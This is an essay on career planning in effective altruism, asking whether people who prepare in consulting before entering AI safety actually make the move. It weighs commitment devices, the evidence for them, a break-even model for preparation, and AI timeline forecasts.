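Maya's reason for staying in consulting matters when judging her non-return. If she decides in 2030 that she can do more good as a donor, and raises her giving from $18,000 to $60,000, she is now consulting mainly for the good it does, which makes it impact-focused work even though she didn't plan it. If she still gives $18,000, her donations do some good but don't explain why she never left.

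For other kinds of work, a researcher would have to ask what people did last month and what would probably have happened without them, because job titles and employers' names aren't enough to show either.

### They come back late

One member of CEA's 2011 team was "unknown" in 2018 and back at CEA by 2022. He may have left and returned, or he may have been doing something useful all along that the commenter on Joey Savoie's post couldn't see. Either way, anyone who treated "unknown" as "gone" in 2018 would have been wrong.

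A short follow-up produces this mistake systematically. Suppose 100 people planned to move into AI safety by the end of 2030. Forty never will. The other 60 are late, and each year a fifth of those still waiting make the move.

| Years after the planned date | Not yet moved | Will never move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 40 |
| 2 | 78 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 40 |

In this example, a researcher who checks after one year and counts everyone still outside the field as permanently lost would report a loss rate of 88%, more than twice the true figure. After five years, the estimate would still be 20 percentage points too high. A three-year check, the longest that *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* proposes, would miss about half of the late returners.

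The same goes for people who entered the field and then left it. MATS now reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and some of the other quarter may come back.

But the 60 late returners in the example are invented, and the real number could be close to zero. Hardly any of the Wisconsin lawyers who started elsewhere had moved into public-interest work nine years later. A long follow-up can also reveal losses that a short one misses, as it did with another member of CEA's 2011 team.

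Until someone returns, the best evidence of their commitment is whether their return is getting any closer. If Maya tells a researcher in 2031 that she will return to AI safety in 2032, and in 2032 that she will return in 2033, she is no closer than before. If she has also moved to a cheaper flat and has two interviews next month, she is probably still committed and has only been delayed.

### They conclude that AI safety isn't the best use of their work

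Some people consider moving into AI safety and decide against it. Maya might decide that preventing pandemics is more urgent, or that she would be a mediocre policy researcher and would only displace a better one. If she left consulting for a pandemic-prevention charity, it would be odd to call that value drift.

She might also come to think that AI safety work does harm. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* wrote that people probably shouldn't start a career in the field unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they would avoid doing more. Someone who took this advice and couldn't explain both would stay away because they cared.

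*Jay Bailey's Shortform* discusses whether joining the safety team at a leading AI company could increase the risk of catastrophe, using Google DeepMind as the example. One reader thought a new member could make things worse only by taking the place of someone more competent, because the team's job is to find evidence of dangerous behaviour. Both people cared about preventing a catastrophe, and one of them was considering not taking the job.

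But a consultant who simply likes her salary can use the same arguments. Savoie distinguished between people who persuade themselves that a selfish choice is the most ethical one and people who admit that they have several motives and have to trade them off. People in the first group don't know they are in it. Another commenter on his post recommended watching what people do, because they often don't know their own reasons. Their behaviour doesn't help much here, since the sincere sceptic and the consultant who likes her salary both stay at the firm.

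The best clue is whether Maya's conclusion requires her to give anything up. Self-interest is a poor explanation if she decides against AI safety and takes a pay cut to work on pandemics, but a good one if she decides against it a week after her promotion and changes nothing else. It would also help if she had written down in 2026 what would change her mind, or if she held her consulting job to the same standard she used to reject AI safety.

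None of this can prove that Maya is rationalising, because a convenient conclusion is sometimes correct. Her old friends from the EA group may not be the best judges either. Some of them now work in AI safety, and if she is right that the work does more harm than good, they would have to reconsider their own jobs.

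## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

If Maya decides in 2032 that AI safety isn't worth working on, nobody can prove that she is rationalising, so most of the advice is about what she could have arranged in 2026. Joey Savoie recommended commitment devices, which make it hard or impossible to abandon a plan. He compared them to keeping only healthy food in the house. An EA Forum post that followed his lists seventeen suggestions, from writing letters to your future self to living in a city with a large EA community. Its author warned that they rested largely on intuition.

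No one seems to have tested any of these safeguards on people preparing to enter AI safety. The closest experiments involved bank customers in the Philippines, American employees saving for retirement and people who already gave to charity every month.

### Locking money away

For people who want to donate but haven't chosen a charity, Savoie suggested a donor-advised fund, an account that pays out only to registered charities. A donor who becomes less altruistic can't take the money back. American donors get their tax deduction as soon as they pay in. Commenters said the funds can be awkward to set up, often need a large first deposit and limit how donors invest the money. Donors also can't use the fund to support a promising project that isn't a registered charity.

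The best-known test of locking money away is Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They offered 710 randomly chosen clients of a rural Philippine bank an account that the clients couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. In all, 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, savings among all 710, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group, a difference of about $8 per person.

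A minority of clients produced most of this gain. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* that only about half of those who opened the account ever added to the opening deposit, and a third paid in regularly. It estimates that the account helped about 10% of the treatment group to save more.

The effect also faded. In a follow-up paper, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) found that after two and a half years the difference had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Even the keenest savers had not kept using the account after the first year. The researchers thought the bank might need to visit clients again to help them set a new goal, or that clients had gradually returned to old habits. Maya's plan has to last more than four years, so the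 33% is more relevant to her than the 81%.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes an account at another Philippine bank, in which holders promised a fixed deposit every week for three to six months and chose their own fine for falling behind. People offered this account increased their savings by 429 pesos on average, compared with 148 pesos for people offered one that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who opened it defaulted and paid the fine, usually because they had overestimated their self-control and set the fine too low to make themselves save. This is a serious problem for voluntary commitment devices, because the people who most need a strong penalty may be the most likely to choose one that doesn't work.

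Maya could copy the design by promising to pay $5,000 to charity if she is still at the firm in 2031. On a salary of $180,000, she would hardly notice the loss, and she might even feel that paying had settled the matter. A $50,000 penalty would be hard to ignore, but she might have to pay it because nobody hired her. She would do better to make the penalty depend on something she controls, such as whether she sends twelve serious applications.

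Donor-advised funds have a different drawback for someone planning a career change. Maya can't use the money in one to cover an $8,000 yearly shortfall at a policy institute or to live on while she looks for a job, so putting every spare dollar into one would protect her donations but make the move harder. Savoie recommended these funds to people who mainly want to help by donating. Maya also needs savings she can spend on herself, but she could spend those on a bigger flat instead of the move. A savings account locked until December 2030 would protect the money until then, but it would open whether or not she had resigned.

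The 10% Pledge has the same limit. The advice post's author called its ability to lock people in to giving one of the strongest reasons to take it, but many pledgers seem to stop giving anyway. Maya could also keep the pledge for forty years without leaving consulting.

Automatic giving has a good record with people who already give. In *Give more tomorrow*, Breman (2011) ran two field experiments in which a charity asked monthly donors to raise their contributions, either immediately or after a month or two. Donors agreed to larger increases when the increase started later, and follow-up data showed that the effect lasted. In one experiment with 1,134 donors, the group that could wait two months gave 32% more. These donors had nothing further to do after agreeing, but Maya would still have to hand in her resignation.

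### Keeping spending down

Under Giving What We Can's Further Pledge, which is stricter than its 10% Pledge, people choose an amount to live on and give away everything above it. A commenter on the advice post worried that someone might take it to avoid buying things she doesn't need, then find years later that she is just as altruistic but can't move to an expensive city for a better job because of the pledge. This is a real danger for Maya, because many AI safety jobs are in places like London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

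A more flexible approach is to commit only future pay rises. In Save More Tomorrow, a retirement plan designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, American employees agreed to put part of each future rise into their pension. They could leave the plan at any time. At the first company to use it, 78% of the people offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after four rises. Their average saving rate went from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

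People who joined may have been about to save more anyway, and there was no randomised control group to check this. Later evidence on automatic saving is much less impressive. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that began to enrol new staff in a pension automatically, raise their contributions automatically, or both. They compared people hired in the year before each change with people hired in the year after. After accounting for everything that happened later, they found that automatic increases on their own raised long-run saving by only 0.2% of income.

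One reason is that many employees without automatic increases raised their contributions themselves. Another is that people opted out of the increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase and 29% accepted the third. People also cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts when they left a firm. Choi and colleagues concluded that changing jobs is a weak point of the whole system.

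These employees had increases unless they refused them, while Maya would be choosing hers, so she might stick to them better. She could also gain a lot. Suppose she starts on $100,000, takes home $70,000 after tax and spends $50,000. By December 2030 she takes home $126,000, or $56,000 more. How much of that increase she gets used to spending decides whether she can live on the $77,000 she would take home from the policy institute:

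| Share of the increase she spends | Yearly spending | Left over at the institute | Left over after giving 10% of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $27,000 | $16,000 |
| A quarter | $64,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| Half | $78,000 | −$1,000 | −$12,000 |
| Five-eighths (the expensive flat) | $85,000 | −$8,000 | −$19,000 |

So she could raise her spending by $14,000 and still afford both the job and the pledge. The weak point that Choi and colleagues found would matter most if she moved to another consulting firm, because she would have to set up the arrangement again just as her salary rose.

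She has to live on less than she could for four years, among colleagues who don't limit their spending. A limit that suits her at 23 might also be unreasonable once she has a child or an ill parent. The advice post warns that being unhappy with your life reliably makes you lose motivation, even while you are doing a lot of good.

### Staying in touch

Jurczyk drew six possible protections against value drift from her interviews. The first on her list is having friends who share your values. Others include acting on those values continuously, having few commitments that conflict with them, living in a way you can sustain, and having the right personality, which people can't arrange. She was reporting what current members believed, so these are hypotheses to test.

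One reader of the advice post described what can happen without such friends. After working at a nonprofit, the reader retrained as a nurse practitioner in Boston, which has a large EA community, but never joined in with it. Fellow students didn't want to hear that an extra clinician does less good than most people think, so the reader stopped bringing it up. The reader then made new professional friends, dated other professionals, spent more on clothes and appearance, and took on a large student debt that made salary the priority in a first job. This happened even though the reader lived near the community, listened to a book about EA and worried throughout about never coming back. The reader planned to start meeting people again.

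Commenters suggested ways to keep some contact during busy years. One, aged 43, expected most people's involvement to rise and fall over their lives, and thought they should plan for this but try not to drop below the level at which people leave for good. Another proposed that local organisers schedule invitations the way language learners schedule flashcards, so that someone who seems to be drifting is invited for coffee within a few weeks, while someone steady might hear from the group every six months. A third pointed out that a busy person may have room for only one EA friend, and that the organiser might not be the best person to be that friend permanently.

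No one has properly tested these safeguards. A local group could run a test cheaply by picking half of its absent members at random, inviting them personally every three months, and comparing how many people in each half had applied for impact-focused jobs two years later.

One commenter with an evangelical Christian background drew on that community's longer experience with drift, which evangelicals call "backsliding." They fight it with small study groups, daily reading and marriage to other believers, and they take aside anyone who seems to be slipping for a talk. The commenter had seen all of these methods work, but had also seen some of them do harm.

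Readers of Savoie's post raised objections about marriage. The person who called dating outside EA "dangerous" defended dating within it as one more commitment device, but admitted that cult leaders also tell followers to date only each other. A critic disliked the suggestion that people should want to keep EA values forever. Another reader noted that the community was then about 70% male and 26% female, so if everyone looking for a partner of the opposite sex stayed inside it, there would be nearly three men for every woman. Men might also start pursuing newcomers and scare them away.

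A partner or friend can help without sharing the cause, and that is much less to ask than marrying within the movement. One commenter, an atheist, said that a religious friend who stopped going to church and felt "meh" about it would deserve a few gentle questions. The commenter hoped that friends outside EA would ask similar questions of someone who had stopped giving to charity.

### Setting a date

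The advice post recommends reviewing your life once or twice a year and sending your future self a letter about why you cared. Its most useful suggestion is to add a list of the changes of mind you would accept, such as those that come from learning more about moral philosophy. If Maya writes that list in 2026, she can't fit it to whatever she wants in 2031. A reader suggested imagining that you have left EA five years from now, working out what went wrong, and trying to prevent it. Both the post's advice and the reader's are only opinion.

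Much more evidence supports deciding in advance exactly when to act. Psychologists call this an "implementation intention", a plan that ties an action to a time or situation, typically in the form "if this happens, I will do that". *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found that such plans help on average. They helped more when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

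The average effect is modest. The Behavioral Scientist, a website about behavioural research, reports 0.27 standard deviations for behaviour and 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings. After one correction for bias, the overall figure falls to 0.15. If 20 out of 100 consultants would move to AI safety without such a plan, then by a standard conversion an effect of 0.27 would raise that to about 29, and 0.15 would raise it to about 25. Writing the plan takes only an evening, so even five more people would be well worth the effort.

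Those numbers are probably too high for a career change. A person who plans to take a pill after breakfast gets a reminder every morning, but Maya has to recognise the moment to leave once, years later, and then keep going through months of applications. "If it is 15 January 2030, I will send my first application" gives her a date she can recognise and put in her calendar, unlike "I'll leave when I've learned enough."

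Given the finding about motivation, a dated plan should help Maya if she still cares but keeps postponing her applications, and it can do little if she no longer wants the job.

The advice post also suggests making commitments public, so that you would lose some status by giving up. But publicity can also reward people before they act. In one experiment, people gave 50% more when they could decide now and pay later. The researchers suggested that donors start to enjoy the social rewards of giving as soon as they decide. If Maya's friends admire her in 2026 for a sacrifice she won't make until 2030, she gets much of the credit four years early. She could delay some of it by asking them to congratulate her when she hands in her notice.

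### Preparing in ways that are useful now or hard to use elsewhere

Savoie would rather people did some good while they prepared. Working at a nonprofit also builds experience, though perhaps more slowly than working at a prestigious firm. He also argued that volunteering can be better than a degree, because people who have worked with you for months can see that you are competent without a certificate.

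His other suggestion was to choose experience that is hard to market to employers outside altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics. If the only easy options are altruistic ones, it takes less willpower to choose them.

For AI safety, the first idea is easier to follow than the second. Maya could ask for projects that advise governments on AI, and an engineer could take a computer security job at an AI company. But an engineer who learns how to make language models safer can usually get well-paid work making them more capable, so technical preparation rules out few other careers. Training in AI policy might rule out more.

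No trial has tested either idea. Most of the Wisconsin law graduates who started in public-interest work didn't stay in it, which is a reason to doubt the first idea.

Narrow preparation can also be expensive. Suppose it leaves Maya with a best alternative salary of $120,000 instead of $180,000. The institute's offer of $110,000 would then be a pay cut of only 8%, which she would find much easier to accept. But if no AI safety employer hires her, she has lost $60,000 a year for nothing. A six-month search might succeed between one time in five and one time in three, so she would be more likely to lose that income than to get a safety job.

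Someone could also prepare for the wrong thing. A commenter on the advice post described a person who avoids general skills so that a high salary can't tempt her, and then can't switch when a more important cause comes along. An engineer would also want a fallback if AI agents had overtaken her skills by 2030.

### What employers can do

Employers can make AI safety jobs more attractive. One reader of the advice post quoted a podcaster, Daniel Gambacorta, who argued that people should choose altruistic work that also brings them ordinary rewards like friends, status and money, because otherwise they will drift towards whatever does offer those rewards. He added that they then have to be careful not to pursue the rewards instead of the good.

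Higher salaries are the obvious safeguard, but they are expensive because an employer can't easily pay one newcomer more than everyone else. The Maya with the expensive flat needs $121,000 to cover her spending. If ten people at the institute do the same job for $110,000, raising all their salaries to $121,000 would cost an extra $110,000 a year, as much as hiring another researcher.

Paying off student loans could cost less, because only some people have them. The best test is still Erica Field's law-school lottery, in which tuition paid at the start drew more students into public-interest law than loan repayments worth the same amount. An institute with $30,000 to offer might therefore do better to pay it all on someone's first day, with an agreement that they return it if they leave within three years, than to spread it over those years. But because the lottery only compared two forms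 of help, it can't show how many more students either form attracted than no help would have.

Governments run similar schemes for doctors who agree to work where doctors are scarce. Counting how many stay can't show whether these schemes work either, because the doctors who sign up may have wanted such work already.

Maya's larger problem is the $90,000 in deferred bonuses she would give up. A funder could replace part of it, though some of the money would go to people who would have moved anyway. Suppose ten consultants receive $30,000 each and move, but eight of them would have moved without the grant. The funder has then spent $300,000 on two extra moves, or $150,000 each. If the funder had more good applicants than grants, it could choose among them by lottery and find out the real cost per extra move.

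### Is it right to bind your later self?

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

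In middle age he does ask. Someone who has received a promise can usually release the other person from it. Parfit suggests that the wife may think her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man and the middle-aged man seems to be someone else.

Thinking of the older man as someone else doesn't clearly favour the younger one. If Maya at 40 is partly a different person, Maya at 23 has less right to decide how the older Maya should live. The stakes also differ, because the Russian gave away land he hadn't yet received and could have found another way to live, while Maya would be committing someone to years of work.

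A reader of Savoie's post made the related complaint that using a commitment device means refusing to cooperate with your future self. You assume that you could change only for bad reasons, when you might change because you learned something. Another reader asked whether the values you hold at 16, 26 or 36 should take priority.

Binding yourself to a promise can go wrong even if your values stay the same. One commenter imagined a woman who promises in 2000 never to eat meat, dairy or eggs again. By 2030, nearly all of these foods are produced without harming animals. Insisting on vegan food now makes her seem odd and prevents hardly any suffering, but she still feels bound by her promise.

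Someone in Savoie's thread replied that there is no safe default, because declining to take precautions is also a choice to accept whatever values your circumstances give you. The advice post adds that a later self may not be acting on better information. People want to belong and be respected, and they can make a decision for those reasons and find an ethical justification afterwards. This could plausibly happen to someone who has spent four years among consultants.

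Still, as another commenter pointed out, to justify a binding commitment you need to trust your present self as well as distrust your later one. A 23-year-old who first heard about AI safety two years ago also has friends she wants to impress, and she knows less about jobs, money and families than she will at 30.

Jurczyk ended her research thinking that people can be fairly confident in their most abstract values, such as caring about the world, but less confident in concrete ones, such as which intervention deserves their time. If she is right, Maya has good reason to commit herself to helping others, but less reason to commit herself to a job in AI policy.

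She can do that with a device that forces her to review the plan, without forcing her to carry it out:

| Device | What it forces | What Maya loses if she stays at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | The money goes to charity | Nothing |
| $20,000 penalty for not applying | Twelve applications or a payment | $20,000, unless she has applied |
| Training that only AI policy employers value | Lower pay in other jobs | Part of her salary |
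| Yearly meeting with a reviewer | An explanation | An evening, and perhaps some pride |

Parfit's Russian could also have chosen a review. He could have asked his wife to consent if he had learned something about the land or the peasants that he didn't know when he signed, and to refuse if he had only come to enjoy being rich. She would then have had to listen to his reasons, which in Parfit's version she has promised to ignore.

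Even a strict lock can have exceptions. Clients of the first Philippine bank could withdraw their money early if they brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof that they had moved away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. The bank had set them in advance, and someone other than the client checked the evidence. No official document can prove an honest change of mind about AI safety, so a person has to judge whether it is honest.

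A review is easier to evade than a binding commitment. Maya could cancel the meeting or tell the reviewer a flattering story, and if she has lost all interest in AI safety, the review probably won't bring her back. But it leaves her free to change course if she turns out to have been wrong at 23. It also catches cases where she would otherwise let the years pass without deciding whether to return.

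### A sample plan

The reviewer should have nothing to gain from the answer, which rules out both Maya's colleagues and her friends in AI safety. She could write something like this in the autumn of 2026 and give the reviewer a copy:

> **Date.** On 15 January 2030 I will send my first application for a job in AI policy. I will send at least twelve by the end of September and leave the firm by 31 December.
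>
> **Spending limit.** I will spend no more than $50,000 a year, plus a quarter of any increase in my take-home pay. If I have a child, or someone in my family needs help, I will set a new limit and write down why.
>
> **Contact.** I will meet someone who works in AI policy every three months and ask what their employer is short of.
>
> **Reviewer.** Ruth, who shared a flat with me at university and works in neither consulting nor AI. We will have dinner every January. I will bring this page, my spending for the year and, from 2031, a list of my applications. If I cancel, she will ring me. She can't make me leave, but I have promised to answer her questions honestly.
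>
> **Valid reasons not to move:**
>
> - I sent the twelve applications and nobody hired me. Ruth and I will decide whether I should try for another year.
> - I have found other work that I think does more good, and I have an offer.
> - I think I can do more good by donating, and I have already raised my giving to at least $60,000 a year.
> - I am ill, or someone depends on my salary. We will look at this again in twelve months.
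> - I have learned something that convinces me AI safety work isn't worth doing. I will write it down, show it to someone in the field who disagrees, and wait three months before I decide.
>
> **Reasons that don't count.** A promotion, a flat that I can't afford on less, or wanting one more year. The firm will owe me bonuses whenever I leave, so waiting for them doesn't count either.
>
> **If the firm offers me more money to stay, I will ring Ruth before I reply.**

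## How much should the risk of not returning count in a career plan?

Even with the date, the spending limit and Ruth's January dinners, Maya might never leave the firm. But a plan that often fails can still be better than starting AI safety work now if it makes her much more useful when it succeeds. A simple model shows how much more useful consulting would have to make her.

### The break-even point

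Suppose Maya has N years in which her work on AI safety would matter. She can start now, or she can spend the first T years preparing and then be m times as useful per year. R is the chance that she works in the field after preparing, divided by the chance that she would still be working in it if she had started now. The two choices are equally good when

m = N / ((N − T) × R)

Her plan takes about five years, counting four at the firm and some time for job applications. With T = 5, these are the values of m at which preparing breaks even:

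| Years in which her work matters (N) | R = 1 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7 |

The R = 1 column shows the effect of the delay alone. With 40 years ahead of her, Maya can make up for losing five of them by becoming 14% more useful, so most of the 2.3 in the last column comes from the risk of not returning. With ten years, the delay alone means she has to become twice as useful, and an R of 0.5 raises that to four times. With five years or fewer, she finishes preparing too late for any value of m to be high enough.

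The same formula shows how much risk a plan can bear. In the 80,000 Hours career guide's example, a year of training raises output for the next four years, but the gain disappears if R is below 0.96.

### People who start at once leave too

Maya might have a 60% chance of moving to AI safety after consulting. If she started in AI safety now instead, she might burn out, lose her job or leave for better pay. If there is a 20% chance that she would have left by the time she'd have finished consulting, R is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, rather than 0.6.

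For the keenest group of Wisconsin law graduates, dividing the 9% who moved into public-interest work later by the 13% who started in it and stayed gives an R of about 0.7, which is far less alarming than the 9% alone. But if one more person had stayed, R would be 0.35. The people who left public-interest jobs had also done some useful work first, which a single check nine years later doesn't count. A better estimate of R would compare the two groups in every year.

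### Why a drop-out rate can't stand in for R

Comparing the share of people who drift away after taking outside jobs with the share who do at EA organisations may give the wrong value for R, because the two groups may have differed before anyone took a job.

Suppose there are two kinds of people. Committed people have a 90% chance of working on AI safety in five years' time and half-hearted people have a 30% chance, whichever route they take, so R is 1 for everyone. Now suppose that 80% of those who start at once are committed, but only 30% of those who go into consulting are. Five years later, 78% of the first group and 48% of the second work on AI safety. A researcher who divided the second figure by the first would estimate R at 0.62 and tell Maya that she had to become 1.9 times as useful over a 40-year career, when 1.14 times would be enough.

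Raw drop-out rates can also make preparing look too safe, because they don't count people like Maya the manager. The two errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so they may not cancel out.

The values 0.8 and 0.5 are therefore illustrations, but Maya can still use them to see whether her decision depends on R. If she has 40 years and expects consulting to make her three times as useful, she should prepare first at either value. If she expects to become only 1.2 times as useful, she should start now at either value.

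### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out any good done during the five years of preparation. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* calls this way of thinking about a PhD badly wrong, because PhD students do real work while they learn. Consultants can do some good too, mainly by donating. If each year of preparation does a fraction d as much good as a year of direct work, the top of the formula becomes N − dT. If N is ten years, R is 0.5 and d is one-sixth, the break-even value falls from 4 to 3.7. If d is a half, it falls to 3.

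The model assumes that an institute would hire Maya now, but most six-month job searches fail. That is a reason for her to apply first rather than prepare first. An offer would give her the choice that the model assumes, and without one she can still join the firm, having lost only some evenings.

**Gains from trying other work.** Maya might discover at the firm that she manages people far better than she writes policy papers. She might also find something more useful to do than AI safety, which would count as a failure in R. But people who start in AI safety right away also learn about themselves, and what they learn is more relevant to whether they should be in the field.

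Uncertainty about m also matters. If consulting leaves four people out of five no more useful than before and makes the fifth ten times as useful, the average m is 2.8. That is above most of the thresholds for a long career, even though the typical person gains nothing.

### Why staying longer favours preparing

Skills are worth more to someone who will use them for longer. Todd's 2020 example of a very engaged group had losses of 10%, 7% and 15% by years five, ten and thirty. If each rate applies to the people who remain at the start of each period, and not to the original group, the share still involved after 30 years is

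0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71

Over a 40-year career, this gives an average of about 32 years of involvement, nearly 27 of them after year five. If people leave at these rates whether they prepare or start at once, so that R is 1, someone who spends the first five years preparing must become about 1.2 times as useful to break even. If 40% of those remaining left in every five-year period instead, the average would be only about ten years, with six of them after year five, and the break-even value would rise to 1.7. High drop-out makes preparing less worthwhile even when the outside job doesn't cause any of it, because fewer people are left to use what they learned.

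In Todd's example, about 58% of the years of involvement come after year 15. But his rates describe people with strong ties to EA, and Maya would weaken hers by joining the firm. For someone who joined in 2020, year 15 is 2035, and it is no longer clear that human work on AI safety will matter by then.

### What 80,000 Hours corrected in 2017

Some doubts about consulting were unrelated to people failing to return. In 2017, 80,000 Hours found that readers were overrating consulting as preparation. For reasons that fit the model well, the organisation advised most people who wanted to work on its top problems to enter the field directly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

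Consulting gives people flexible career capital, which helps a bit in many jobs. Someone who already knows which problem to work on usually gains more from career capital specific to that problem, so m is lower than it looks. People can also build good career capital in jobs that do good immediately. This lowers m further, because Maya after five years of consulting should be compared with Maya after five years in AI policy, where she would also have improved.

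80,000 Hours also thought that discount rates for committed, talented people had risen in some fields, so that work now was worth much more to those fields than the same work in a few years. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a five-year delay in a 40-year career requires an m of 2.5 even if R is 1. The discount-rate argument was the weakest of its reasons. A year later, the organisation wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its own survey's findings on discount rates, though it didn't think this changed its core advice.

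It made an exception for people who are very unsure what to aim for, since they may need skills that are useful anywhere, but Maya isn't one of them. The correction was also slow to reach readers. 80,000 Hours drafted two long articles on career capital in 2018 but published neither, so its guide kept giving the old impression, without a warning note, for about another year.

### What if there are only a few years?

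People use "transformative AI" to mean systems that change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the speed of technological progress. If it arrives in 2029, Maya's plan to start AI safety work in 2031 will probably fail, even if she stays committed to it.

In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years and reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job done on a computer, by about 2028 to 2030. Bottlenecks might delay automated research until the early 2030s. Or progress might stall for decades. He said that career capital becomes more valuable the more time people have.

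Todd suggested that most people plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario. Some people conclude that everyone should plan for the shortest one, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would count for most. Todd partly disagreed, because a new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help. He thought young people should lean towards the middle scenario, while established people, who have less left to gain from preparing, could concentrate on the short one.

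Todd said a person's impact peaks when their rising ability crosses the falling value of each person's help. More precisely, it peaks when their ability stops growing fast enough to make up for that fall. If Maya's ability grows by 30% a year while the value of help falls by 20%, her impact rises by 4% a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If her growth slows to 20%, her impact falls by 4% a year (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

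To put the scenarios into the model, suppose they give Maya 3, 8 and 40 years. She can't just use the middle one, because the long scenario contains so many more years of work. She has to add up the years in all three, weighted by their chances, and compare that total with what would be left after five years of preparing. The chances and weights here are invented:

| Chances of 3, 8 and 40 years | Value of a year's work in the short scenario | R = 1 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.5 |
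|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | same as in the others | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | five times as much | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | same as in the others | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | five times as much | 3.9 | 4.9 | 7.9 |

If every year counts equally, preparing stays fairly attractive even when Maya thinks the short scenario is 70% likely. It looks much worse when she also thinks work in that scenario is unusually valuable.

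#### Forecasts since May

Recent forecasts support the lower rows. In October, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most people, including himself, had expected slower progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters shortened their timelines in response to METR's report on how far Anthropic had automated its own AI research, though it notes that many sceptics remain. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

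*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results soon enough, and should spend the next 6 to 12 months campaigning for a pause or a much slower pace. On that view, five years of preparation is far too long for the most likely scenario. But half the probability falls after the median, and a successful campaign for a pause would give people more time to prepare.

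#### When a few months matter most

The model also assumes every year within a scenario is worth the same. A 2026 essay on policy careers argues that this is wrong for policy. It contrasts a normal career, in which someone does a similar amount of good each year for 30 years, with one in which a few short openings account for most of the good. The essay's main comparison is March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years on pandemic plans, but others were just in the right place and reacted quickly.

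If f is the share of a career's value that falls in the preparation period, the break-even formula becomes

m = 1 / ((1 − f) × R)

If half the value falls in the next five years, Maya needs an m of 2.5 with an R of 0.8, even if her career lasts until she is 65. She would need the same m if she had only ten equally valuable years. If 80% of the value falls in the next five years, she needs an m of 6.3 with the same R.

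According to the essay, a six-year PhD is hard to defend on these assumptions. It also reports that some people have gone from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow policy question within a year, which suggests that much shorter preparation can work. In May, Todd similarly recommended a quick course, conversations with people in the field and as many applications as possible. He said people who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, then try again. With ten years left and an R of 0.8, two years of preparation require an m of only 1.6, compared with 2.5 for five years.

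A consultant could leave early if an opening appeared in AI safety. But she would have to notice it from outside the field and resign within weeks, perhaps just before a bonus. Whether she returned would then depend on a decision she had less time to make.

### The case for preparing anyway

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, thinks people who work on AI risk may be giving up too easily on slow plans. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

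A project that takes five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if time were no concern. Ord applies this to writing a book, and his list of slow but valuable work includes doing a PhD, making a major career change and rising through a large organisation. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still expected transformative AI to be about a decade away.

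He also gives a reason to value general skills. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the technology and the government may be different, so plans that depend on today's details could be useless. This partly counters the 2017 case for narrow career capital. For example, a consultant who has learned to run organisations may adapt more easily than someone who spent five years working on a law that is no longer in force.

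Ord's 80% covers only the risk that AI arrives too early. If Maya also has an R of 0.5, her plan keeps about 40% of its value, before counting the five years of work she gave up. Several items on Ord's list, such as founding a research field or training students, are already work on the problem, so the people doing them don't have to return to it. Much of Todd's 10-to-100-fold gain doesn't depend on returning either. He was describing ten years of promotion inside government, and nobody has shown that four years at a consulting firm help a career in AI policy to a comparable degree. Ord adds that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of being too late.

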